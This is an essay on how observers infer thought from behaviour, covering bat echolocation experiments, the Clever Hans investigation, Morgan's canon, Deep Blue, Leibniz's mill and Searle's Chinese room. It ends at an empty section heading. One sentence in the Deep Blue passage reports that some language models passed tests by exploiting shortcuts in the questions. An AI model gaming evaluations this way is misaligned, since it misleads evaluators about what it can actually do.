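Whalers never heard the sperm whale's clicks, and nobody recorded the high-pitched calls of bats until 1938. But everyone could see what those calls made possible, because bats fly through dark caves without hitting the walls. Naturalists argued about how bats do this from the 1790s to the 1940s, and for most of that time the prevailing opinion was against the correct answer.

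### Spallanzani and Jurine

Lazzaro Spallanzani, an Italian priest and physiologist, began to ask how bats fly in the dark after watching his captive owl fail to do so. One night in 1793 the owl flew too close to the candle that lit the room, put it out, and then crashed into the walls. Bats had no trouble in the same darkness, according to an account reproduced in History of Information's *Lazaro Spallanzani Discovers Echolocation or Biosonar*.

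He first suspected that the bats were using some faint light he could not see. *Vespertilio*, an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, describes his tests. When he put small hoods on the bats they stopped flying, but a hood of very light material had the same effect, so he attributed this to the constraint rather than the dark. He then gummed their eyes shut, covered them with discs of leather, and finally destroyed them. The blind bats still flew from one room to another without touching the door frame. The University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar* reports that some he released even came back from a night's hunting full of insects.

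Spallanzani was convinced that the other four senses could not replace sight, so he suspected that bats had a sense that people lack. He was reasoning by elimination, like the Stoics' dog at the three roads. This method fails if the reasoner rules out the right option, and Spallanzani had wrongly ruled out hearing.

The Geneva surgeon Louis Jurine corrected him. *Experiments on bats deprived of sight*, an English summary from 1798, reports that Jurine set up willow twigs six inches apart in a room, and blinded bats flew between them without touching any. One blind bat stopped short at a net, searched it until it found a hole, and went through. Jurine then plugged the bats' ears. They pulled out the cotton he tried first, so he used a paste of turpentine and wax, after which they flew badly. A horseshoe bat with its ears full of wet tinder managed tolerably well while it could see, but after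 he blinded it, it flew head first into the ceiling and beat its wings against the twigs. He concluded that bats use hearing in place of sight to find objects.

Spallanzani's results were messy. One long-eared bat flew badly with its ears bound but very well with them sewn up, and a bat whose eardrum he had pierced fell when he threw it into the air and died the next morning. He also worried that plugging a bat's ears might hurt or frighten it as well as deafen it, so he fitted tiny brass tubes into the bats' ears. According to Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 14.1*, bats with open tubes flew normally and bats with wax-filled tubes were disoriented. Since both groups had brass in their ears, discomfort could not account for the difference.

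A modern experiment supports the control. In *Ortungsleistungen der Fledermaus Rhinolophus ferrumequinum bei ein- und beidseitiger Ohrverstopfung*, Flieger and Schnitzler (1973) put open plastic tubes in the ears of greater horseshoe bats and had them fly between nylon strings 15 cm apart, less than half their wingspan. The bats got through cleanly on 83.2% of flights.

### Cuvier's theory of touch

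Georges Cuvier, the most influential naturalist of the period, thought bats found their way by a heightened sense of touch, mainly in the wing membrane, rather than by hearing. According to the University of Bristol account, he ridiculed Spallanzani and had no evidence for his own view, yet it prevailed for more than a century. Spallanzani had already tested touch by coating bats in varnish and flour paste, and they had flown as skilfully as before.

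The theory had some basis. Jurine had noticed that torpid bats ignored his finger but drew back when he blew on them gently, so they evidently felt moving air. Innovations Report's *Bats Use Touch Receptors on Wings to Fly, Catch Prey, Study Finds* describes more recent preliminary evidence from John Zook, a neurobiologist at Ohio University, that touch receptors on the wings help bats keep their height and catch insects. But a bat that feels the air with its wings may still find walls by some other means, and the varnish experiment was direct evidence that it does.

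Touch was probably easier to believe in because people can feel a draught and can imagine more sensitive skin detecting more. It is much harder to imagine hearing a wall, which makes no sound. The French physicist Joseph Sauveur had tried to measure the limits of hearing around 1700, so Oxford University Press's claim that nobody in the eighteenth century could conceive of a sound too high for human ears is doubtful. In 1820 the English chemist William Wollaston suggested that some insects hear sounds above our range. People had the idea of inaudible sound for most of the century in which they preferred touch, but did not use it to explain how bats fly in the dark.

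Spallanzani's work on bats was neglected partly because only a small part of it became widely known, and much of it was still unpublished in 1958. Many zoologists who accepted Cuvier's theory may never have heard of the brass tubes, and if so, they lacked evidence rather than reasoned badly from it.

People made much the same mistake about blind people. The French philosopher Denis Diderot met a blind man who could tell when he was near an obstacle, and Diderot thought the man felt the air on his face. The American Foundation for the Blind (1966) cites a later survey that lists fourteen theories of this ability, some of them occult. According to the American Foundation for the Blind (1964), the dispute lasted until about 1940, when graduate students at Cornell University showed that blind people detect obstacles by hearing.

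### Wires and a detector

In 1908 the American zoologist Hahn repeated many of the old experiments, apparently without knowing of them. He stretched vertical wires across a room to count the bats' collisions. Bats with vaseline on their wings avoided the wires as well as ever, but deafened bats hit them more often. Hahn concluded that "the sixth sense of bats is located in the inner ear" (quoted in *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills*, a review by Griffin's former student Grinnell), but he could not say what the bats were hearing.

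In 1912, soon after the *Titanic* sank, the inventor Hiram Maxim proposed that bats find their way in the dark by listening for echoes of their own wingbeats, and that ships could detect icebergs in a similar way with low-pitched sound. He was right about echoes but wrong about wingbeats, as the English physiologist Hartridge pointed out in 1920. An object reflects little sound if it is much smaller than the sound's wavelength. At 15 vibrations a second, roughly the rate of a bat's wingbeat, the waves are about 23 metres long, and a twig would hardly disturb them. At 50,000 vibrations a second, they are about 7 millimetres long. Hartridge therefore suggested that bats use very high sounds.

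Nobody could test this until the Harvard physicist George Washington Pierce built a detector for sounds above the human range. Donald Griffin, an undergraduate who had not read Hartridge, brought him a cage of little brown bats, and the detector picked up many sounds that neither man could hear. But it picked up almost nothing when the bats flew around the room. So in 1938 Pierce and Griffin reported only that bats can make such sounds, and suggested that the sounds might be social calls.

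Griffin returned to the problem in 1939 with Robert Galambos, another graduate student, who was learning to measure an animal's hearing from the tiny voltages that sound produces in its inner ear. Galambos found that bats' ears responded to sounds of up to 98,000 vibrations a second. The two also discovered that flying bats had seemed silent because both the calls and the detector were highly directional, so they had to aim the detector straight at an approaching bat to pick up its calls (Griffin, 1998, *Donald R. Griffin*).

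For the main experiments, they divided a soundproofed room with a row of wires hanging from the ceiling. Kettering's *Catching Up With Nature* gives the spacing as a foot. They counted how often bats hit the wires when unimpaired, when blindfolded, with their ears plugged and with their mouths tied shut. They also recorded each bat's calls as it approached, to compare the calls before hits and misses. Every impairment was reversible, so they could test the same bat with and without it.

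Intact bats hit a row of wires on 36.5% of flights, and blindfolding them did not change the figure, according to Papers Past's *Blind Flying*, a newspaper report from December 1941. Bats with plugged ears hit the wires consistently. For comparison, little brown bats have a wingspan of about nine inches, so one that flew straight at the row with its wings spread, ignoring the wires, would hit one about three times in four. The actual rate for such a bat would be somewhat lower, because bats partly fold their wings at each beat.

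Earlier work had shown that bats need to hear, and the experiments on the mouth addressed what they need to hear. Griffin and Galambos tied the bats' mouths shut and sealed them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. Grinnell reports that these bats were completely disoriented until a tiny crack appeared in the seal. Like Spallanzani's open tubes, the crack served as a control, because the bat was still gagged and presumably still uncomfortable, but its calls could get out.

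### What the silence was worth

*Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* recounts Spallanzani's report that his blinded bats flew silently except for the fluttering of their wings. He was mistaken because the bats' calls were too high for people to hear. A little brown bat's call sweeps from about 80,000 vibrations a second down to 40,000 in a few thousandths of a second, while people rarely hear anything above 20,000. A few centimetres from the bat's mouth, the calls average 109 decibels, about as loud as a chainsaw, yet no instrument of the 1790s could have registered them. A listener would have heard nothing whether or not the bats were calling, so hearing nothing was not evidence that they were silent.

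Spallanzani heard no calls from his bats, which was good evidence that they made none low enough in pitch for people to hear. Oilbirds also find their way by echoes, and Alexander von Humboldt heard them clicking loudly as they flew when he entered a cave in Venezuela. Spallanzani would have noticed if his bats had clicked like that.

During the Second World War, Sven Dijkgraaf had no ultrasonic equipment in the occupied Netherlands, but he heard faint ticks as bats flew past and independently worked out that they were using echoes. Spallanzani might not have been able to hear these ticks, since he was 64 when he began his experiments and most people that age have lost much of their hearing for high sounds.

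Pierce's detector shows how much the power of a search can depend on how people use the instrument. It picked up a caged bat very well when the bat was in front of its horn, but poorly when the same bat flew across the room. The failures to detect calls in flight seemed to reflect the bats' behavior, until further experiments showed that they resulted from where the horn was pointing. Griffin and Pierce had been right to conclude so little from those failures.

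Galambos had a similar problem with his amplifier, whose limit could easily have been mistaken for the limit of the bats' hearing. In *Robert Galambos*, he recalls that his supervisors had ordered one that went up to 20,000 vibrations a second, and that Albert Grass, who built it, doubled the limit because he expected them to want more. Within a week it was clear that the bats' ears responded to even higher frequencies.

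### What the sceptics denied

Griffin and Galambos expected people to doubt them, so they filmed their experiments. Scientific American's *What Bats, Bombs and Sharks Taught Us about Hearing* repeats Griffin's story that when Galambos first presented the findings, a distinguished physiologist seized him by the shoulders and shook him, saying "You can't really mean that!" Radar and sonar were still military secrets, and *Donald R. Griffin* (Gross, 2005) reports Griffin's remark that most people found it "not only implausible but emotionally repugnant" that bats might do anything similar. The film and visits to the laboratory soon convinced the sceptics.

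Those who rejected hearing as the explanation all accepted that bats avoid wires. They could not conceive how hearing could guide the bats, and concluded that it did not. This is an argument from incredulity about a mechanism. Since bats avoid obstacles somehow, anyone who rejects hearing has to believe in some other means, while the same argument about a mind may not require an alternative. They should therefore have compared the strangeness of hearing a wall with the strangeness of feeling one through a coat of varnish. Someone who denies that cranes talk faces no such comparison, because she can say that they are just making a noise.

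Griffin had succeeded against other people's incredulity, but he later made a similar mistake himself. For years he thought of echolocation, the name he gave this skill in 1944, as a way of avoiding collisions. He ruled out the idea that a small insect could return an echo loud enough for a fast-moving bat to hear. In the early 1950s he took equipment into the field and found that bats call throughout the pursuit of an insect, with the same rapid buzz they produce when avoiding wires. He wrote that in the earlier period "our scientific imaginations had simply failed to consider" the possibility.

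### Steering and judging

Avoiding obstacles is a perceptual skill, and it is not clear that it involves judgement. A bat changes course if someone moves the wires, but a thermostat also responds to changes. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* describes a simulated bat with two ultrasonic sensors that steers left or right according to which sensor receives the weaker echo, with a similar rule for up and down. It avoids obstacles without any internal model of its surroundings. Real bats may do something more elaborate, but the simulation shows that steering around obstacles does not require judgement.

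Other bat behaviour comes closer to judging. Jurine's blind bat searched the net before it flew through the hole, and bats in later experiments by Griffin's collaborators quickly learned to tell pebbles from flying insects. Either behaviour could involve judgement, or it could be only a simple search or a learned response to certain echoes. Knowing that bats use echoes does not settle the question, because we can know how information reaches a bat without knowing what the bat does with it.

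From 1976 Griffin argued that many animals are conscious and that scientists should study their awareness. Gross reports that the response was often harsh, and that one critic called his writings on the subject "the satanic verses of animal cognition". Griffin had been right about bats when many scientists thought he could not be, but that is little reason to think he was right about consciousness. In 1941 a doubter could visit the laboratory, watch a bat with a sealed mouth blunder into the wires, and see it recover when the seal cracked. Griffin had no comparable experiment on animal awareness, and his books on it contained no new data.

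## Clever Hans: success that nobody could explain

The zoologists who doubted that bats steer by hearing rejected a true explanation because they could not imagine how it worked. In Berlin in 1904, many people made the opposite mistake about a horse named Clever Hans. They saw him answer sums correctly, could not find out how he did it, and concluded that he was thinking.

Hans was a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the free exhibitions that von Osten gave in his courtyard around noon each day. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, moving his head or walking up to things. Asked to add two-fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten. Asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also told the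 time, spelled words using a table that gave each letter a pair of numbers, and indicated which note spoiled a chord. When he got an answer wrong, he could nearly always indicate by how much if asked. Experienced educators thought he was at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

This was hard to dismiss as a circus trick, because von Osten took no money and Hans also answered other people when his master was away. One of them, the zoologist Schillings, arrived as a sceptic and within a week was regularly getting correct answers from Hans.

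### The commission of September 1904

On 11 and 12 September, thirteen men met to investigate. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo, a vet, a physiologist and Carl Stumpf, who directed the university's psychological institute. During one series of questions, the circus manager watched the whole of von Osten while the others each watched a different part of him, such as his eyes or his left hand, but nobody saw a signal. In another series, von Osten stood hidden behind the questioner, and Hans still made very few mistakes.

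The commission concluded that nobody was deliberately signalling to Hans. It also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar" and said the case deserved serious investigation. It did not say whether Hans could think, because it had met only to find out whether von Osten was cheating. Many people nevertheless took the report to mean that Hans could think, because they saw no other way he could be getting the answers right if he was not following signals.

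Stumpf did not draw that conclusion, but he had been prepared to. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, he says he was ready to change his views on animal minds once a careful examination showed that only conceptual thinking would explain the facts. This standard is strict if the examination would have found any other explanation that existed. Otherwise, an investigator who has run out of ideas may think he has met it.

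The inference from "we can find no other explanation" to "there is none" therefore has its own linking premise, that if there were another explanation, we would have found it. In September 1904 this was false. Stumpf admits that he did not expect the signals to be movements, because he could not believe a horse would see what a circus manager missed. He suspected some kind of faint whisper. Like Spallanzani with hearing, he had nearly ruled out the right answer before testing it. Other people proposed von Osten's hat, coat, smell, body heat and thought waves from his brain.

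Suppose the odds were 99 to 1 that Hans was relying on a cue rather than calculating, and that the watchers had a 5% chance of spotting a cue if he was using one. Their failure to spot any would reduce the odds only to about 94 to 1. The 5% figure is reasonable, because even after Stumpf had published the explanation, visitors whom Schillings had told about the movements kept coming back from the courtyard to say that they couldn't see them.

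Those who alleged fraud had made a similar mistake. They were right that Hans was following signals, but they assumed that signals had to be deliberate. Both sides thought that either the horse was clever or his owner was a cheat.

### What Pfungst found

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that October and November, mostly in a tent in the courtyard. His most important test was whether Hans could answer a question when nobody present knew the answer, as he should if he could work it out himself. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Pfungst mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse.

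| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A horse that could really read numerals would have scored about as well in both columns, so the test had a very good chance of detecting the ability if Hans had it. These failures are evidence that he could not do arithmetic, while discovering a cue would only have weakened the evidence that he could. Von Osten replied that Hans noticed when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and played about. Anyone who accepts this excuse can never count a failure on such a test against the horse.

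Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinkers to test whether he needed to see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Some later accounts misreport these figures. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, gives them as the results for questioners who did and did not know the answer.

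An earlier attempt with smaller blinkers shows how easily the test could have misled people. Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, and by that count Hans was right about half the time without seeing anybody. General Zobel, an admirer of the horse, had already told a newspaper that Hans could answer with his right eye covered, probably because of a similar test in which Hans could still see.

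Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that the jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre. Schillings's was four or five times as large.

The questioner might have moved his head because the horse had stopped tapping. To check, one observer timed the head and another timed the horse's foot, using stopwatches that measured fifths of a second. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the head nearly always moved first. The readings for von Osten were less consistent, and in one observer's first eight trials the foot appeared to move first every time. The results improved with practice, but the best evidence came from making the movements on purpose. When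 Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans would also start tapping if somebody merely stooped to write a note.

This explained details that had seemed to show intelligence. Von Osten leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, and Hans tapped faster the further his questioner leaned, so he seemed to be hurrying to finish a long job. When the jerk came while Hans's foot was already on its way down, he seemed to be about to tap once too often and then to think better of it.

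Von Osten had also done experiments, which seemed to confirm his own theory that Hans could hear questions people only spoke in their heads. Hans was wrong in 19 of 20 trials when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for instance by closing his nose and mouth, and right in all 28 when he didn't. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the sound blocked, and even when he had not silently asked anything. Von Osten's expectations had evidently affected his movements. Trials like his would have come out much the same whether or not the theory was true, so they were no evidence for it.

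### A man in the horse's place

In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part. Someone stood beside him and concentrated on a number, and he tapped with his hand until he thought he saw a sign to stop. Of 25 people, some as young as five, 23 made the same kind of involuntary movement as the horse's questioners, and none of them guessed what he was watching for. In other trials, 12 people thought of one of a few words, such as "up", "left" or "no", and Pfungst named the right one in 73% of 350 attempts, compared with about 25% at best from guessing.

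Pfungst then recorded head movements with levers that traced them, enlarged, on smoked paper. The upward jerks of four people averaged one millimetre, and Pfungst responded to them in about three-tenths of a second, the same reaction time he estimated for Hans. These experiments show that the movements were not peculiar to von Osten or a secret code. They also made fraud a less likely explanation, because an honest man could give the signals without knowing it.

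One result remained unexplained. In five of the commission's trials, Schillings gave Hans a number, and von Osten, who had not heard it, asked the horse to do a sum with it. Hans usually tapped the original number instead of the answer. Pfungst suggests that somebody in the courtyard was still thinking of the number and gave it away, but he did not follow this up and says he cannot be sure.

Stumpf drew a much broader conclusion from the case than Pfungst did. He wrote that if four years of patient teaching had not brought out a trace of conceptual thinking, this confirmed the old view that animals lack it, for every animal up to and including the hoofed mammals. But Hans got his bread and carrots for stopping when a head moved, so he had no need to learn arithmetic, and his failure to learn it is weak evidence that no horse could. Pfungst warned that Hans had lived alone in a courtyard,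 cut off from most of what a horse naturally does, and he refused to rule out traces of conceptual thought in the animals closest to humans. He thought only that nobody had yet shown it in any animal or proposed a suitable way to look for it.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists often tell the story of Hans as a warning to follow Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed it in 1894. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony discover the trick by accident, while putting his head through the railings, and then take weeks to perfect it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have supposed that Tony understood latches.

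Taken literally, the canon would not have helped much in September 1904. An observer following it prefers a lower explanation if one works, and nobody could then name one. To prevent the mistake about Hans, the canon would have to require observers to presume that a lower explanation exists even when they cannot find it. That is a much stronger rule and needs a stronger justification. It is also not always clear which explanation is lower. Detecting a movement of a fifth of a millimetre takes better eyesight than most people have, and Stumpf found it hard to believe that a horse could see so well.

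Morgan's canon is usually justified by simplicity, but Morgan himself rejected that justification. He saw that it is often simpler to say that an animal thought the matter through than to describe a long history of accidents and habits. In essays from 1998 and 2005, Sober looked for another justification and found none that supports the canon in general. One kind of simplicity even favours the higher faculty. If humans and chimpanzees do the same thing, and humans do it by reasoning, then inheriting reasoning from a common ancestor takes fewer evolutionary changes than each species arriving at the behaviour in its own way. Sober thinks the remedy for seeing too much of ourselves in animals is to test each claim, not to bias the tests the other way. In his view, a fair default would favour neither explanation, and the observer would ask how probable the evidence is under each.

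The canon, which favours explanations by lower faculties, can still give the right answer in particular cases, as it does for Hans. But the evidence against him was that he failed questions nobody present could answer, and the canon would have added nothing to that evidence.

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the error that the canon encourages "anthropodenial", the refusal to admit that animals share human traits when they may. He argued that if two closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the mental processes behind their actions are probably alike too. So when a chimpanzee made up with a rival after a fight, he assumed by default that something like human reconciliation was going on, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

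De Waal's argument is strongest for apes and much weaker for horses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived roughly 90 million years ago. It also depends on the two species really doing the same thing. Hans and a schoolchild both answer "seven" when a teacher asks for three plus four, but only the child can still answer when the teacher doesn't know the sum. Observers who compared only the correct answers would have missed this difference.

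Researchers sometimes assume by default that an animal lacks a mental capacity, for statistical reasons. In a standard test, the researcher starts from a null hypothesis, often that there is no effect, and rejects it only if the data would be very surprising were it true. In a 2014 paper, Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss agreed that this practice can be biased against animals, especially when scientists treat wrongly crediting an animal with a capacity as a worse error than wrongly denying it one. But they argued that the method itself does not require the bias. Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true, and statistics does not require the null hypothesis to be that the animal has no mind. In their view, absence may be a convenient starting assumption for one experiment, but people should not come to believe it just because the experiment finds nothing.

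Cameron Buckner argued in 2013 that scientists often measure animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought, an error he calls "anthropofabulation". People like to believe that they reason their way to conclusions, when they may have relied on a habit or a cue they did not notice. An animal that does the same then seems to fall short of a standard that people rarely meet themselves. Pfungst's laboratory subjects, for example, gave away their thoughts by moving their heads, and when he asked them how he was reading their thoughts, their explanations were always wrong.

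Buckner's fair default is to hold people and animals to one standard. If relying on a cue disqualifies a horse, it should also disqualify a person, and the tests should be equally fair to both. Hans still fails at arithmetic under this standard, since most people can add two numbers for a questioner who doesn't know the total. But anyone who says that an animal is only responding to what it has learned, and so doesn't really think, would also need to show that people do something different. A common standard combined with Sober's comparison of probabilities seems the fairest of these proposals. De Waal's point about kinship can then affect the initial probability of a capacity, and so carry more weight for an ape than for a horse.

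### Turing and the moving standard

In a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing made a remark about machines that fits Hans's admirers well. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if it seems to have little plan behind it, we are not much tempted to call it intelligent. One person may therefore find an object intelligent while another, who has worked out the rules it follows, does not.

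Turing described an experiment in which a man follows written rules for playing chess and passes the moves to an opponent in another room, who has to guess whether he is playing against the rules or another rather weak player. Turing said the opponent might find it quite hard to tell. But the man applying the rules can see exactly how they produce each move, and is unlikely to be impressed.

Philosophers disagree about whether Turing meant only to describe how people react or also to say that intelligence depends partly on those reactions. The remark is convincing as a description of how people react. But if intelligence depends on whatever reactions people happen to have, Hans would have been intelligent in August 1904 and stupid by the end of the year, although he was still doing the same thing. A defender could reply that only reactions under controlled conditions count, but the need for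 controls suggests that people's reactions can be mistaken.

Researchers in artificial intelligence have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it by a known method. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet. Chess is the standard example. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat every human player would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining enormous numbers of positions. Hofstadter told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not.

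Hofstadter had believed that only general intelligence could produce chess of that standard, because he could not conceive of another way to do it. He learned from Deep Blue that there was another way. Such a change of mind can look like moving the goalposts when it comes from critics of artificial intelligence, but it was reasonable to stop treating good chess as proof of general intelligence, just as it was with Hans's correct taps and arithmetic.

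Knowing how a machine works does not by itself show that it cannot judge, just as accountants would still be able to add if neuroscientists discovered how they do it. A known method counts against judgement if its results don't depend on what is relevant to the question. Hans's method worked only when somebody else did the sum, whereas Deep Blue could play good moves in positions nobody had seen before, with nobody there who knew the answer. Its choices changed with the features of the position that matter in chess, so it meets at least the minimal definition of judging, though a stricter definition might require more. The same difference matters for language models, some of which have passed tests by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

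## Leibniz's mill and Searle's Chinese room: seeing the parts and finding no thought

Nobody in von Osten's courtyard could see how Hans got his answers. Philosophers have also imagined machines in which an observer can inspect every part and follow every step and still find no thought. The best-known examples are Leibniz's mill, from 1714, and the Chinese room, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In both cases the observer knows how the machine gets from one state to the next but cannot see how anything that works that way could think.

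### A walk through the mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology*, a short summary of his philosophy, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asks the reader to suppose that a machine thinks, feels and perceives because of the way its parts fit together. He says that if the machine were enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it, as into a mill, the visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. By "perception" he means any inner state that represents things, conscious or not. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances (things without parts, such as souls) and not to machines.

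With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A machine has only parts with sizes, shapes and motions, and everything it does follows from these.
2. Enlarging the machine does not change how it works, so a visitor could see everything relevant.
3. The visitor would see nothing that explains a perception.
4. So sizes, shapes and motions cannot explain perception.
5. Nothing has a natural property that its own nature cannot explain.
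6. So no machine naturally perceives.

Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, traces the fifth step to a 1669 letter in which Leibniz wrote that we must not attribute properties to bodies if we cannot derive the cause of those properties from the bodies' essence. Most of his opponents would have accepted this, although the English philosopher John Locke allowed that God might have given matter the power to think.

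Step 5 is a form of the linking premise. It is more plausible than "if it could think, we would understand how", because it concerns what someone who knew all the secrets of nature could explain. But the visitor to the mill does not know them all. Her visit shows at most that she cannot explain perception by parts pushing one another. The argument depends on the move from step 3 to step 4, the claim that nobody ever could.

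Leibniz designed a calculating machine. A visitor walking through an enlarged version would see toothed drums turning wheels, but she wouldn't see any sums unless she already knew which positions stood for which digits. So her failure to see arithmetic is no evidence that the machine isn't doing it. Leibniz could reply that knowing the code would let her see how the wheels add, but that no code would show her how they think. He may be right, but he would then be relying on a claim about thought, not on what the visitor saw.

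Leibniz knew that such arguments can go wrong. In the *New Essays*, his reply to Locke, he warns that we must not deny what we do not understand, though we may deny whatever is absolutely unintelligible. In a 1702 reply to the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, he says that being unable to conceive something does not prove it impossible, unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. But he gives no general way to tell the absolutely unintelligible from what people have not yet understood.

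Leibniz's own record suggests that this is hard to do. In *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, Duncan notes that a few lines before the mill in the *New Essays*, Leibniz uses the same form of argument against Newton. He argues that matter does not attract other matter, except by miracle, because nobody could conceive of a mechanical explanation of how it would. Newton's theory succeeded anyway, and physicists still do not explain gravity by small parts pushing one another. Duncan adds that Leibniz's mistake about gravity need not mean he was wrong about minds, because thought might be just as hard to explain by other physical means. Still, the mistake is a reason to be wary of Leibniz's sense of what matter can do.

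Leibniz also had reasons that do not depend on what anyone can imagine. He defined perception as the expression of many things in one thing. A machine is a collection of parts and not truly one thing, so by this definition it cannot perceive. He thought that traces in a brain no more amount to perception than an accurate image of a room in a mirror does. Lodge thinks Leibniz probably had this argument in mind in section 17. Duncan disagrees because he reads sections 16 and 17 as an argument for the definition, and such an argument cannot assume the definition. Elsewhere Leibniz argues that matter is passive and that perceiving is an activity.

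These arguments are not appeals to ignorance, but they would not have convinced a materialist such as John Toland, with whom Leibniz was arguing at the time. Toland would have denied that whatever perceives must lack parts. Duncan suggests that Leibniz used the definition to explain his own view and the mill to persuade people who did not share it, which would mean that he gave his opponents the weaker argument.

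People who use Leibniz's mill to argue that computers cannot think often overlook that the argument applies equally to brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, someone walking through an enlarged brain would at best see squirts of chemicals between the neurons, and nothing to explain conscious experience. Leibniz could accept this because he did not think that brains perceive either. But anyone who believes that brains think cannot consistently use the argument against computers.

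### Searle in the room

Searle's main example was a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale University had written to answer questions about stories, including questions whose answers the stories left out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could correctly answer whether he ate the hamburger by using stored information about restaurants. Some researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind.

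Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and they identify symbols only by shape. He does not know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that he is handing out answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

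Searle argues that if strong AI is true, anything that runs the right program thereby understands Chinese. He could run the program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false. The argument is valid, and Searle has better evidence for his second premise than the visitor to Leibniz's mill has for her conclusion. She only looks at the machinery from outside and sees no thought there, while Searle does the machine's work himself, and people can normally tell whether they understand a language. A few critics have replied that he might understand Chinese without being aware of it, but they would need some reason to think so.

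Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines that think, and that something with a different chemistry might think too. He denies only that running a program is ever enough for thinking. Yet he also says that Schank's computer understands exactly nothing, like a car or an adding machine. That conclusion requires a further premise, that the computer has nothing relevant besides its program.

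Whether the room judges depends on how judging is defined. If the story says instead that the man was very pleased with his hamburger and left a large tip, the room's answer changes from no to yes. The room therefore passes an outward test of judgement, at least for stories about restaurants. Searle could reply that nobody in the room is judging anything about hamburgers, because nobody there knows that the symbols refer to them.

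### Could the whole system understand?

A common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese although he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. He argued that if he does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does.

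That last step is doubtful. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains may solve equations to help us catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines people outside the room sending in questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle. If anybody understands these questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is poor evidence that nobody does.

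Searle complained that people who make the systems reply assume that something in the room understands. As far as he could tell, their only reason was that the right program was producing the right answers, and whether that is enough for understanding was the point in dispute. He was right. The systems reply only removes a reason to believe that the room does not understand Chinese, without giving any reason to believe that it does.

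Searle also said it was hard to imagine how anyone not in the grip of an ideology could believe that a man and some bits of paper together understand Chinese. This incredulity matters more in his reply to people who proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in an elaborate system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse, and asked where the understanding was. He added that the man could run through the whole pattern in his head. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in this reply he relies on the intuition, familiar from Leibniz, that waterworks do not understand.

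People who make the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They propose putting it in a robot with cameras, arms and legs, so that it can connect its symbols with things. Searle answered that in proposing this they give up the idea that thinking is only manipulating symbols. He also thought the robot body would add no understanding, because the man in the room would receive the camera signals as more meaningless symbols and could move the robot's legs without knowing it had any.

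Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the computational theory of mind, replied that a man in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. The failure of that link does not show that every link would fail. Fodor could not say at the time what the right kind of link would be, so his reply leaves the question open.

### What supports Searle's premise

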